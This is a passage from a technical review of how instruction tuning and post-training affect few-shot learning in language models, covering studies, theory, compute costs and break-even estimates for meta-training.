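Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, reach a more dramatic conclusion. They compared eight pairs of models, with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters, on several sets of problems, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedCalc (about 1,000 clinical calculations such as dosages and risk scores). They used Pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's 20 answers is right.

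The table gives Pass@20 on GSM8K for five of the pairs. All prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Base, zero-shot | Instruct, zero-shot | Base, 8-shot | Instruct, 8-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

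The instruct version scored lower zero-shot in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 33 points. With eight demonstrations, each version scored higher in four pairs, and no gap exceeded 7.4 points. On this evidence, post-training hurt zero-shot performance and left few-shot performance roughly unchanged, the reverse of what most other studies found.

Differences in how the models were evaluated probably explain most of the zero-shot gap. Munjal and colleagues had the base models start one answer with each of the 20 most probable first tokens, which produced 20 different attempts. A small language model then picked the final answer out of each text. The instruct models sampled 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05, which makes a model nearly always choose the most probable token, so their answers were nearly the same. The instruct models also had to write their answers in JSON, a strict data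 format.

Varied attempts matter a great deal under this measure. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in 20 is

1 − (1 − p)^20

A model that is right one time in five would then pass 98.8% of the time if its 20 attempts were independent, but only 20% of the time if it repeated the same answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the true advantage is smaller, but it always favours the base models.

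The scores also suggest a problem with format. The instruct version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8 zero-shot, 17 points above Kimi K2, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters. Kimi K2 cannot be that much worse at school arithmetic, and it scored 95.8 when it had eight demonstrations to copy. Cheng and colleagues, who corrected their scoring script, found no similar gain from demonstrations for strong instruct models on the same problems.

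On MedCalc, the base models stayed ahead with one demonstration in the prompt, but luck may explain part of their lead. This makes the result weaker evidence that post-training hurts. The base version beat the instruct version in seven of eight pairs, by 19 points for Llama-3 70B and 15 for Kimi K2. The lead comes from three of the seven categories (risk, severity and diagnosis), where the base version won all 24 comparisons. Answers in those categories are usually small whole numbers, such as points on a clinical scale, so 20 varied guesses will often include the right one by luck. In the other four categories, the base version won 16 comparisons, the instruct version won 13, and three were ties.

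The MedCalc tables also appear to contain a copying error. The smallest Qwen3 base model's one-shot scores match the 8-billion-parameter base model's zero-shot scores in every category.

Munjal and colleagues also used Math-Perturb, which alters competition problems from a set called Math-500 so that memorised solution patterns no longer work. Kimi K2's instruct version fell from 94.2 on the original problems to 76.3 on the altered ones, and Llama-3 70B's fell from 59.8 to 22.2. The paper's tables include no base-model scores on the altered problems, so these drops can't be attributed to instruction tuning. On the original problems, the gap between base and instruct versions depended on the grading program. Qwen3-14B's base version led by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another. The researchers left a comparison with identical sampling for both versions to future work, and without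 one their results are weak evidence about the effect of post-training.

### Why tuning on one task can erase in-context learning

Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, use a theoretical analysis to give a clearer account of how the damage could happen. They studied a model small enough to solve with exact formulas. It has a single attention layer, the part of a language model that lets each position in the text draw information from the others. The layer's query and key weight matrices determine how strongly one position attends to another, and its value matrix determines what information passes between them. They made the layer linear by leaving out a step that normalises the attention strengths.

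The model's tasks are also simple. An input x is a list of d numbers, and the right answer is

y = θ · x + noise

where θ is a list of d hidden weights that defines the task. A demonstration is a pair (x, y). In pretraining, θ changes from one prompt to the next, so the model can do well only by working out θ from the demonstrations. Fine-tuning then trains the model on one fixed task θ_0 with no demonstrations in the prompt.

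The errors depend on the noise variance σ², which is the lowest error any model can reach, and on S, the variance of the part of the answer that depends on x. A model that always answers zero has an error of σ² + S. The table uses σ² = 0.1, S = 1 and d = 20. Its last two columns assume unlimited demonstrations. The opposite task is −θ_0, in which every answer changes sign, much as in a test with flipped labels.

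| Training | θ_0, zero-shot | θ_0, few-shot | −θ_0, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | σ² + S = 1.1 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 0.1 |
| All attention weights, zero-shot loss | σ² = 0.1 | σ² + S = 1.1 | σ² + S = 1.1 |
| Value matrix only, zero-shot loss | σ² + 2S/(d+4) = 0.183 | σ² + S/(d+4)² = 0.1017 | σ² + S/(d+4)² = 0.1017 |
| Value matrix only, zero-shot and few-shot loss | σ² + 2S/(d+4) = 0.183 | σ² = 0.1 | σ² + 4S/(d+4)² = 0.1069 |

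Pretraining produces a model that can do any task, but only from demonstrations. If the d inputs are independent and equally variable, the model needs d(1 + σ²/S) − 1 demonstrations in the prompt (21 here) for its few-shot error to be as low as its zero-shot error.

Tuning all the attention weights reverses this. The best solution for the zero-shot loss writes θ_0 into the value matrix and sets to zero the query and key weights that compared the new input with the demonstrations. The model then attends equally to everything in the prompt, and with n demonstrations its prediction is

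ŷ = (1/(n+1)) × [ θ_0 · x + Σ_i (θ_0 · x_i + c y_i) ]

where c is a constant. With no demonstrations, only θ_0 · x remains, which is the right answer. With nine, the new input contributes only a tenth of the average, and the rest is unrelated to it. As n grows, the prediction shrinks to zero and the error rises to 1.1, even on the task that the model was tuned for. The zero-shot loss never penalises this, because none of its prompts contain demonstrations.

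If the tuning changes only the value matrix, the query and key weights survive and the model can still compare inputs. It learns a fraction of θ_0, here 1/24, as a permanent bias. After many demonstrations of a task θ, its estimate of the task is off by

θ_0/24 + (w − 1) θ

where w is the weight that the model gives to what it learns from the demonstrations. With w = 1, the mistake is θ_0/24 for every task, which adds 1/576 of S, or 0.0017, to the error.

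Adding a few-shot loss on θ_0 changes w to 23/24. For the task θ_0 the two terms cancel, and the error falls to the minimum. For −θ_0 they add up to θ_0/12, and the extra error is four times as large as before. The model has learned a bias correction that suits only θ_0. At d = 20 the extra error for −θ_0 is only 0.007, compared with the 1.0 that tuning all the weights adds, and it shrinks as d grows.

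MetaICL and similar methods also train with demonstrations in the prompt, but they usually raised scores on new tasks. The harm comes from a few-shot loss on a single task, whereas these methods draw a different task for each sequence. A fixed bias towards one task then lowers the loss on some sequences and raises it on others, so the model has to use the demonstrations. In Lee and colleagues' formulas, training on varied tasks corresponds to the pretraining stage, which gives the lowest few-shot error in the table.

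### The same test on a real language model

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, and tested it on humanities and other subjects. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and attached these to different parts of the attention layers. The table gives accuracy in percent, and STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

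| Weights tuned | Humanities, zero-shot | Humanities, 7-shot | STEM, zero-shot | STEM, 7-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Key only | 66.4 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 74.1 |
| Value only | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Value only, with few-shot loss | 69.6 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 65.3 |

Much of this fits the theory. Tuning all three matrices raised zero-shot accuracy on humanities by 5.7 points and lowered 7-shot accuracy by 4.1, so adding demonstrations now reduced accuracy. Tuning only the value matrix gave a slightly larger zero-shot gain and a smaller few-shot drop. Adding a few-shot training loss recovered 0.6 points on humanities but lowered accuracy on STEM by 6.

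Other results fit the theory less well. Even value-only tuning lost 2.4 points on 7-shot humanities, and the few-shot loss did not restore the original score. Tuning only the key matrix preserved few-shot accuracy better than tuning only the value matrix in all four subject groups, although the key matrix is one of the parts that should not be tuned under the theory. The key-only model also learned less about humanities, which may be why it lost less few-shot accuracy.

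The test is also small, with 1,000 questions across four subject groups. If the groups are equal in size, the accuracy for each group has a sampling error of about 3 points. Lee and colleagues call the experiment illustrative, not conclusive. They also note that the model had probably already been instruction-tuned, so it is not a clean example of a pretrained model.

### Fine-tuning on a single answer format

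An older experiment found a far larger drop in performance. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model, on RTE, a dataset where the answer is always "True" or "False", then gave it one-shot prompts for other tasks. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False", and after 500 steps, more than 99% of its English-to-German translations were too. Its one-shot score on TriviaQA fell from 17.6% to 0.2%, and its translation and summarisation scores fell to zero.

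Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation, and they showed that it comes first in training, with the model learning to answer "True" or "False" before it learns which answer is correct. They shuffled the RTE labels, so that the data taught the format but not the task, and compared the weight updates from the shuffled and original data. The cosine similarity between the updates was near 1 at the start of training and about 0.2 after 400 steps.

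Their remedy, ProMoT, keeps the format out of the model's own weights:

1. Freeze the model and train a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before each input. It mostly learns the answer format.
2. Freeze the soft prompt and fine-tune the model with the prompt still attached.
3. Keep the soft prompt for the tuned task and remove it for all others.

ProMoT scored slightly higher on RTE than ordinary fine-tuning (92.8% against 92.1%) and kept the one-shot TriviaQA score at 17.6%. Summarisation scores rose a little above those of the untuned model. English-to-German translation fell from an already poor 4.0 BLEU to 2.0. When Wang and colleagues used English-to-French translation as the tuning task, ProMoT raised the English-to-German score to 15.5 BLEU, so some of the skill carried over to a related task.

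In one control experiment, ordinary fine-tuning with one RTE demonstration in every training prompt did not protect the model, which scored 0.03% on TriviaQA. This fits Lee and colleagues' formulas, in which training on demonstrations from a single task does not favour keeping general ability. In another, ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of RTE and English-to-French translation kept TriviaQA at 15.8%. Adding a second task with a different answer format prevented most of the TriviaQA loss, but scores for summarisation and English-to-German translation still collapsed.

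All of these models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and mT5 was already weak at few-shot tasks before fine-tuning. Modern post-training mixes many formats, so a drop this large is more likely when someone fine-tunes a model on a single task and then uses it for others.

Other work suggests that models keep their in-context learning ability even when post-training makes them worse at using it. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) propose that a model first infers which task a prompt poses, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the tuning data. When they altered prompts to look less like the tuning data, they recovered in-context learning that instruction tuning had apparently removed. The gains from mixing weights are also consistent with this explanation, since this partial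 adaptation adds no new knowledge.

### Post-training that preserves the ability

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that models became worse at finding a fact in a long text after instruction tuning on chat-style data. The paper notes that common instruction datasets contain few examples that require the model to use information from earlier in the text. Its method adds a marker to those examples during training. Adding the same marker to a prompt later restores some of the lost ability, while scores on general tasks stay about the same. The experiments test the use of information in the prompt, which few-shot learning requires, but not few-shot learning itself.

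Spectrum Tuning, from Sorensen and colleagues, targets few-shot learning more directly by training a base model on sequences of many examples from one source. In one test, the model predicts a person's next answer in an opinion survey from up to 21 earlier answers. Gemma 3 12B got 42.1% right as a base model and 40.4% as an instruct model. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the average loss (the negative log of the probability given to the true answer) rose from 1.50 to 4.10. That corresponds to a typical probability of 22% for the base model and under 2% for the instruct model, which was often confident and wrong. Spectrum Tuning brought the loss down to 1.36 and accuracy to 42.6%.

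Sorensen and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter by keeping the data fixed and changing which outputs count towards the loss. They measured, among other things, how many different valid answers the model gave in 100 attempts at tasks with many possible answers.

| Outputs that count in training | Description only | Three demonstrations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |
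| First output only, as in instruction tuning | 37.9 | 33.0 | 44.0 |
| Last output only, as in MetaICL | 17.1 | 35.4 | 39.6 |
| No tuning (base model) | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Released instruct model | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |

Training on only the first output in each sequence taught the model to follow a description but made it worse than the base model when given demonstrations alone. Training on only the last output left the model slightly worse than the base model when it had demonstrations. With only a description, it beat the base model but gave fewer than half as many valid answers as the other two trained versions. Training on every output lets the model practice following descriptions and using demonstrations in the same sequence. However, accuracy on multiple-choice tasks hardly differed between the three versions, so the choice of which outputs to train on matters mainly for producing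 varied answers.

The kind of training data also mattered. Sorensen and colleagues trained one version on questions with a single correct answer and another on the same amount of their own data. With three demonstrations, the first gave 21.2 different valid answers and the second 35.5. Training on many examples per prompt is therefore not enough if the examples only require the model to recall what it already knows.

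Models trained with Spectrum Tuning did about as well as their base versions on general capability tests, and generally worse than the instruct versions. In chat, they often ignored requirements such as a word limit. A developer who needs both kinds of behaviour would have to keep two models or find a way to combine them.

### What has been measured on newer models

There is less evidence on recent models. The newest model in İrsoy and colleagues' study is Llama 3.3, from December 2024. Sorensen and colleagues tested Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but only at 8 to 14 billion parameters. Munjal and colleagues tested far larger models, including Kimi K2, but with the scoring problems described above.

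Tests of related abilities give mixed results. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce random outcomes with stated probabilities. It measured the gap between the stated and actual frequencies by total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published every stage of its training, the distance grew at each step:

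- base model: 0.236
- after supervised instruction tuning: 0.321
- after training on preferences between answers: 0.411
- after reinforcement learning on checkable answers: 0.442

Further pretraining of another model on computer code did not cause this damage, so extra training alone is not the cause. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models know how characteristics are distributed in real populations. In every family, instruct models matched or beat their base versions overall, although they did worse on a few tasks. Neither study measured few-shot learning, because neither put demonstrations in the prompt to teach a new task.

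Outsiders cannot compare many commercial models with their base versions, because the developers do not release the base versions. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists open models with published weights for each stage of post-training, including OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. OLMo 3 also has a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without supervised instruction tuning. Running the same few-shot tasks on all of these versions, with the same sampling and scoring, would show which stage lowers the scores.

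## What does the training cost, and when does it pay for itself?

Tuning a model on many tasks takes little compute compared with pretraining it. The runs in the earlier sections took between 36 GPU-hours (MetaICL) and roughly 18,000 TPU chip-hours (Flan-PaLM), and used between 0.01% and 2.5% of the pretraining compute. The trial runs before the final one can use more compute than the final run. Tuning saves compute overall only if the tuned model replaces something that uses more, such as a larger model or a long prompt. A small meta-trained model that replaces one eight times its size makes up for its training compute after about 106,000 predictions.

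### Compute for a single run

A chip-hour is one accelerator chip running for one hour. The research groups used several kinds of GPU and two generations of Google's TPU chips, so their hours are not interchangeable. An estimate of the arithmetic allows a fairer comparison. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, use a common rule of thumb. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read one token, which is one multiplication and one addition per parameter. It needs about 6N to train on one, because training must also work out how to change each weight. Training on T tokens therefore takes

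operations = 6 × N × T

T0 is an exception with half the count, because its encoder and decoder each hold about half the parameters and each token passes through only one of them.

The operations column below applies this rule and is in units of 10^18.

| Method and model size | Hardware and time | Chip-hours | Tokens processed | Operations (10^18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaICL, 0.77B | 8 GPUs, 4.5 hours | 36 | at most 246 million | 1.1 |
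| FLAN, 137B | 64 TPUv3 chips, 60 hours | 3,840 | at most 246 million | 202 |
| T0, 11B | 256 TPUv3 chips, 27 hours | 6,912 | about 25 billion | 825 |
| OPT-IML, 30B | 64 A100 GPUs, 19 hours | 1,216 | 2 billion | 360 |
| OPT-IML, 175B | 128 A100 GPUs, 72 hours | 9,216 | 2 billion | 2,100 |
| Flan-PaLM, 540B | 0.2% of pretraining compute | about 17,600 (TPUv4) | – | – |
| Symbol tuning, 8B | 64 TPUv4 chips, 64 minutes | 68 | at most 328 million | 16 |
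| Symbol tuning, 62B | 128 TPUv4 chips, 4.7 hours | 597 | at most 328 million | 122 |
| Symbol tuning, 540B | 512 TPUv4 chips, 6 hours | 3,072 | at most 82 million | 265 |

The FLAN and T0 papers report TPU cores (128 and 512), and a TPUv3 chip has two cores. For Flan-PaLM, Wei and Tay give only a share of PaLM's pretraining compute, 0.2%. They also put half of that pretraining at 4.4 million TPUv4-hours, so 0.2% of the whole is about 17,600. Symbol tuning takes about 17, 149 and 3,072 chip-hours per 1,000 steps at the three model sizes. Wei and colleagues ran 4,000 steps on the two smaller models and 1,000 on the largest. They started from Flan-PaLM, so these hours are in addition to its instruction tuning.

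MetaICL (Min and colleagues) and FLAN both trained for 30,000 steps and processed the same number of tokens, 245.76 million. Each step used 8 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens for MetaICL and 8,192 tokens for FLAN. FLAN's model has 178 times as many parameters, so its run took 178 times as many operations.

FLAN's instruction tuning used 246 million tokens, 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion that its base model, LaMDA-PT, was pretrained on. Wei and colleagues put the tuning at just under 2% of the pretraining steps. The share of steps is larger because each tuning step covered 8,192 tokens, while a pretraining step must have covered up to 200 times as many. Tokens are the better guide to compute, which grows with the amount of text and not with the number of updates.

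Training the final T0 model took 27 hours. Min and colleagues contrast their 4.5 hours with 270 hours for T0, but *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* gives 270 hours as the total for every training run in the project, including preliminary tests. T0's training was still the heaviest of the early runs relative to its size. The whole project trained on 250 billion tokens, so the final run, at a tenth of the total time, covered about 25 billion, or 2.5% of the trillion tokens its base model was trained on.

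### The cost of finding a recipe

The T0 project used ten times as much TPU time in total as it took to train the released model. For the larger OPT-IML, Iyer and colleagues compared nine limits on the weight of large datasets in the training mixture, then ten mixtures of their data sources, tuning the 30-billion-parameter model for 4,000 steps each time. If each run took as long as the final run at that size, those 19 runs used about 23,000 GPU-hours, 2.5 times as much as the final run at 175 billion parameters. The team needed more runs to test the number of tasks, the use of demonstrations and the share of reasoning data.

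Copying a published recipe avoids most of this. This is one reason symbol tuning, which started from the finished Flan-PaLM, seems to need so little compute. A recipe's hyperparameters may still need checking on a new model, though, and symbol tuning's mixed results with the 8-billion-parameter version suggest that a recipe doesn't always work at another model size.

### Post-training budgets in 2025 and 2026

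Recent models go through much longer post-training, and reports on three open models give figures for it. Most of this training is for reasoning, conversation and tool use, so none of the totals measures the training needed to improve few-shot learning.

The smallest budget was for EngGPT2, an Italian-English model from the company Engineering Group with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports about 250,000 A100 GPU-hours for all of the training, or €500,000 at €2 per hour. Post-training took about 4,000 of those hours (1.6%), which cost €8,000. It accounted for only 0.6% of the operations because the GPUs ran at well below 10% of their peak speed, since generating text token by token and stopping to evaluate leave much of a chip idle. That number of operations is about equal to the estimate above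 for OPT-IML at 30 billion parameters.

The Allen Institute for AI spent far more on Olmo 3. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days (16%). This is up to 221,000 GPU-hours and $440,000, although some of the cluster was probably idle for part of that time.

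The itemised stages show where the time went:

- Supervised fine-tuning ran with four different learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 GPU-hours, and three quarters of it went into versions that the team did not choose. Evaluation and merging took another 12 hours.
- Training on preferences between pairs of answers needed about 18 hours for a full set of learning rates, on 64 GPUs per job, but cluster failures stretched it over several days.
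- Reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of them lost to instability.

After the first release, the team continued the reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1. That added about 113,000 GPU-hours.

Some instruction data also enters training before post-training starts. Olmo 3's "midtraining" stage, which the Olmo 3 report counts as part of building the base model, mixes instruction data and worked reasoning into 100 billion tokens of high-quality text. That is about 400 times as much text as FLAN's tuning run processed, although only part of it is instruction data. The base model is therefore no longer a clean baseline for measuring what instruction tuning adds.

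The third model is Evon v3.3, which the Indian company Gnani.AI built for English and eight Indian languages on top of a base model from Nvidia. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports about 17,205 GPU-hours for supervised tuning and 763 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning improved mathematics, science questions and instruction following, but it also caused a problem that GPU-hours don't measure. The share of Indian-language extraction questions that the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because the scoring did not require an answer in the language of the question.

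### Labelled data and human writing

The table below gives the size of each collection. Most figures come from Longpre and colleagues' timeline of public collections and a similar count by Iyer and colleagues.

| Collection | Tasks | Labelled examples | Templates or instructions per task | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaICL | 142 in all, 33 to 61 in a training run | 3.5 million in all, 0.4 to 0.8 million in a run | none | nobody |
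| FLAN | 62 | 4.4 million | 10 | the researchers, about 620 in all |
| P3 (used for T0) | 62 to 280 | 12 to 13 million | 6 to 12 | 36 volunteers, 2,073 in all |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 1,613 | 5 to 12 million | 1 | 88 contributors |
| OPT-IML training set | 1,545 | 17.9 million | 1.7 | mostly reused |
| Flan Collection | 1,836 | 15 million | varies | reused, with hundreds of new ones |
| Symbol tuning | 22 | at most 0.55 million | ten layouts, no instructions | nobody |

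The ranges reflect differences in how each group defines a task, so Longpre and colleagues warn that their numbers are estimates. P3 has 62 tasks in their timeline and 280 in the count by Iyer and colleagues, while the T0 paper lists 177 datasets. Collections with many examples can also have few tasks. The multilingual collection xP3 has 81 million examples but only 71 tasks.

The collections also overlap. Iyer and colleagues note that SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, appears in almost all of them. Their eight sources list 2,207 tasks and about 40 million examples. They removed duplicates and anything too close to the test data, and capped the size of each task, which left 1,667 tasks and about 18 million examples.

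Labelled data cost the researchers in these papers little because universities and companies had already built the datasets, over many years, to train and test models on individual tasks. Most were free to download. Labelling the 819,200 examples in MetaICL's largest training set from scratch, at 30 seconds each, would take about 6,800 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, for a training run of 36 GPU-hours. Anyone whose tasks have no public data, for instance in a language with few datasets or a specialised branch of medicine, would have to pay for labelling.

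Writing templates takes much less time. Assuming ten minutes each, FLAN's 620 would take about 100 hours and P3's 2,073 about 350. Min and colleagues did without templates, arguing that they take a lot of work to write and make performance unstable. They also tested how much instructions help, using 32 training tasks and 12 test tasks for which T0's volunteers had written instructions. Channel MetaICL scored 42.2 without instructions, 45.3 with one per training task and 46.9 with all 267, an average of 8.3 per task. The first 32 instructions therefore added 3.1 points, and the other 235 added 1.6.

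Not all of that gain depends on the training. With direct scoring, the untrained model rose from 34.5 to 45.2 when its test prompts included an instruction. Min and colleagues argue that collecting more tasks is a better use of effort than writing instructions, because Channel MetaICL reached 49.1 without instructions when it trained on all 61 tasks. But that score is an average over 26 test tasks and the 46.9 is an average over 12, so comparing them doesn't show which is the better use of effort.

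### The running cost of demonstrations

In-context learning avoids a training run for each new task, but the model has to process the demonstrations for every prediction. If each of the k demonstrations is as long as the query, the model processes k + 1 times as much text as for the query alone, and the computation grows by about the same factor.

Liu and colleagues worked this out for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their test sets had a median of 41 demonstrations of 98 tokens each, plus 103 tokens for a query with its possible answers. One prediction takes

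2 × 175 billion × (41 × 98 + 103) ≈ 1.4 × 10^15 operations

A query without demonstrations needs about 3.6 × 10^13, a fortieth of that. Demonstrations add computation when MetaICL is trained as well as when it is used. Min and colleagues trained the version without demonstrations on sequences of 256 tokens, a quarter of the length used for MetaICL. Where the training tasks resembled the test tasks, this version, with no demonstrations in the prompt, did almost as well as MetaICL and needed less computation both to train and to run.

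Prompt caching removes much of the repeated work. In a model that reads from left to right, each token's key and value vectors, the lists of numbers that later tokens draw on in the attention layers, don't depend on what comes after it. The operator can therefore compute the vectors for the demonstrations once, store them and reuse them for each new query. Liu and colleagues estimate that this reduces computation by a factor of about 41 in the GPT-3 example. The demonstrations have to come first and stay exactly the same, so a system that picks the most similar examples for each query, or reorders them, has to compute most of the vectors again.

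The stored vectors take up far more room than the text. Their size is

memory = 2 × tokens × layers × numbers per vector × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. With 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens, the text itself fits into about 66 kilobytes. GPT-3 has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers, so at four bytes per number the cache comes to 144 gigabytes, or more than nine megabytes per token. Keeping that in fast memory for every task would be expensive.

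Newer designs need much less memory. In Evon v3.3, only six of the 52 layers keep vectors that accumulate as the prompt grows. In each of those six, the attention heads (parallel units that each look for different information) share two sets of keys and values. With 128 numbers in each key and each value, and two bytes per number, a token needs about six kilobytes. The same 32 demonstrations would take about 100 megabytes, about 1,500 times less than in GPT-3. This makes very long prompts more practical, and they can improve results. Before post-training, Evon scored 59.2 with 8,000-token prompts and 81.7 with 128,000-token prompts on the in-context learning tasks of HELMET, a benchmark for long prompts.

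A user who pays by the token gets only part of the saving. When Anthropic introduced prompt caching in August 2024, it charged 125% of the normal input price to store a prompt and 10% to reuse it. If a prompt has 16 demonstrations, each as long as the query, and reading the query costs one unit, each request costs 17 units without caching. With caching, the first request costs 21 units and later ones cost 2.6, so caching pays off at the second request. The user still pays 2.6 times as much for each later request as for a query without demonstrations.

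### The break-even point

Tuning costs compute once, and any saving comes with each prediction. The number of predictions after which the two balance is

n = training cost / (cost per prediction before − cost per prediction after)

Suppose that a tuned model with N_s parameters replaces a larger one with N_l, and that both read prompts of L tokens. With 6 operations per parameter per token for training and 2 for prediction,

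n = 6 N_s T / (2 (N_l − N_s) L)

MetaICL provides a real case. With channel scoring, the meta-trained GPT-2 Large (770 million parameters) matched GPT-J (6 billion) on average. The training took

6 × 0.77 billion × 245.76 million ≈ 1.14 × 10^18 operations

With prompts of 1,024 tokens, each prediction saves

2 × (6 − 0.77) billion × 1,024 ≈ 1.07 × 10^13 operations

Dividing the first by the second gives about 106,000 predictions. These can be spread across several tasks because the model learns a new task from its prompt, so ten tasks with 10,600 predictions each would also cover the cost.

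The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as above.

| Situation | Predictions to break even |
|---|---|
| 770-million-parameter model replaces a 6-billion one | 106,000 |
| Four candidate labels, with the whole prompt rescored for each | 26,500 |
| A meta-trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 replaces the 1.5-billion one | 65,000 |
| Ten training runs to find the right settings | 1.06 million |
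| Both models cache 16 demonstrations and read only about 60 new tokens | 1.8 million |

Caching matters most because it reduces the saving on every prediction while the training cost stays the same. The estimate also assumes that the two models are equally good at the task. GPT-J was still better on question answering, so no number of predictions would justify switching for that task. The formula omits the cost of labelled data and staff time.

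Meta-training saves little money at this scale. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues assume for newer chips, the MetaICL run costs $72. If the GPUs work as efficiently on predictions as they did in training, each prediction saves about 1.2 seconds of GPU time, or $0.0007. After a million predictions, the operator has saved about $600 net. A day or two of an engineer's time would cost about that much, so meta-training a small model to save compute makes sense only for a system that handles many millions of requests.

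Tuning can also replace the demonstrations in the prompt. If a tuned model does as well without them as the untuned one does with them, both models have the same size and the parameters cancel out of the formula:

n = 3T / D

where D is the number of demonstration tokens that each prediction no longer needs. With D = 1,000, the compute pays for itself after about 740,000 predictions for FLAN, 6 million for OPT-IML and 75 million for T0. T0 takes longest because it trained on the most text.

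The accuracy condition often holds, as it did for FLAN on most types of task. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, T0 reached a median accuracy of 66.9% with no demonstrations, while the model it started from reached 49.6% with them. But if the operator can cache the demonstrations, D falls almost to zero, and saving compute is no longer a reason to tune, though higher accuracy still is.

Most people pay nothing for the training because they download an instruct model that the developer has already paid to tune. The developer spreads that cost over all of its users, and a popular chatbot makes far more than seventy-five million predictions, which would be a lot for one company.

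### Gain beside cost

The table lists the cost of each final run alongside the gains from earlier sections. Few-shot gains are the difference between the tuned and untuned model when both have demonstrations in the prompt.

| Method | Chip-hours | Gain in points | What the tuned model can replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaICL, 0.77B | 36 | 4 to 6 few-shot | a model eight times larger, except on question answering |
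| FLAN, 137B | 3,840 | 10 to 25 zero-shot, 1 to 15 few-shot, depending on the type of task | demonstrations, on most types of task |
| T0, 11B | 6,912 | 18 zero-shot | demonstrations, which lower its scores |
| OPT-IML, 175B | 9,216 | 0.4 to 20 few-shot, depending on the test | demonstrations, on three of four sets of tests |
| Flan-PaLM, 540B | about 17,600 | 2 few-shot on MMLU, 9 on BIG-Bench Hard | nothing measured |
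| Symbol tuning, 62B | 597 | 14 with an instruction and arbitrary labels, 1 on ordinary prompts | a 540B model, if labels are arbitrary |

Symbol tuning offers the largest saving, but in a narrow setting. When labels were arbitrary, the symbol-tuned 62-billion-parameter model slightly outscored the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM. By the same formula, with 1,024-token prompts, the tuning would pay for itself after about 125,000 predictions. With meaningful labels and an instruction, however, Flan-PaLM led by almost 7 points, so someone who can give the labels meaningful names would gain more from doing that.

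For a developer, the alternative to tuning is often a bigger model, and how the two compare depends heavily on the benchmark. The few-shot scores that Iyer and colleagues gathered allow a rough comparison. On BIG-Bench Hard, going from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to the 540-billion one raised the score by 11.7 points but required about nine times as much compute per prediction. Instruction tuning raised the larger model's score by a further 8.8 points, using 0.2% of its pretraining compute and adding no compute per prediction. On MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, the larger model added 16.2 points and tuning added 2.2.

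## Can synthetic or unlabelled data replace the labelled tasks?

Training sequences built from ordinary text can provide much of the benefit of labelled tasks, at least for small models. Training on these sequences raised few-shot scores by 1 to 9 points over the same model without them, and beat training on labelled tasks in most direct comparisons. The best version still used 37 labelled tasks to sort the text. Computer-generated tables need no labelling, and training on them taught a 7-billion-parameter model to learn from hundreds of demonstrations. But the gains, up to 15 points, were on tables, and the one language test showed no improvement.

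### Exercises made from plain text

Any text contains exercises with known answers. A program can hide the last sentence of a paragraph, ask a model to write it and compare the result with the original. Chen, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Improving In-Context Few-Shot Learning via Self-Supervised Training*, built few-shot training data this way. (This is not the Chen group that developed in-context tuning.) They used four kinds of exercise:

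- write the sentence that follows a passage
- fill in between 1 and 20 hidden words
- complete the last phrase of a sentence, or judge whether a proposed phrase is the right one
- tell an original passage from one with shuffled sentences or with sentences from another document

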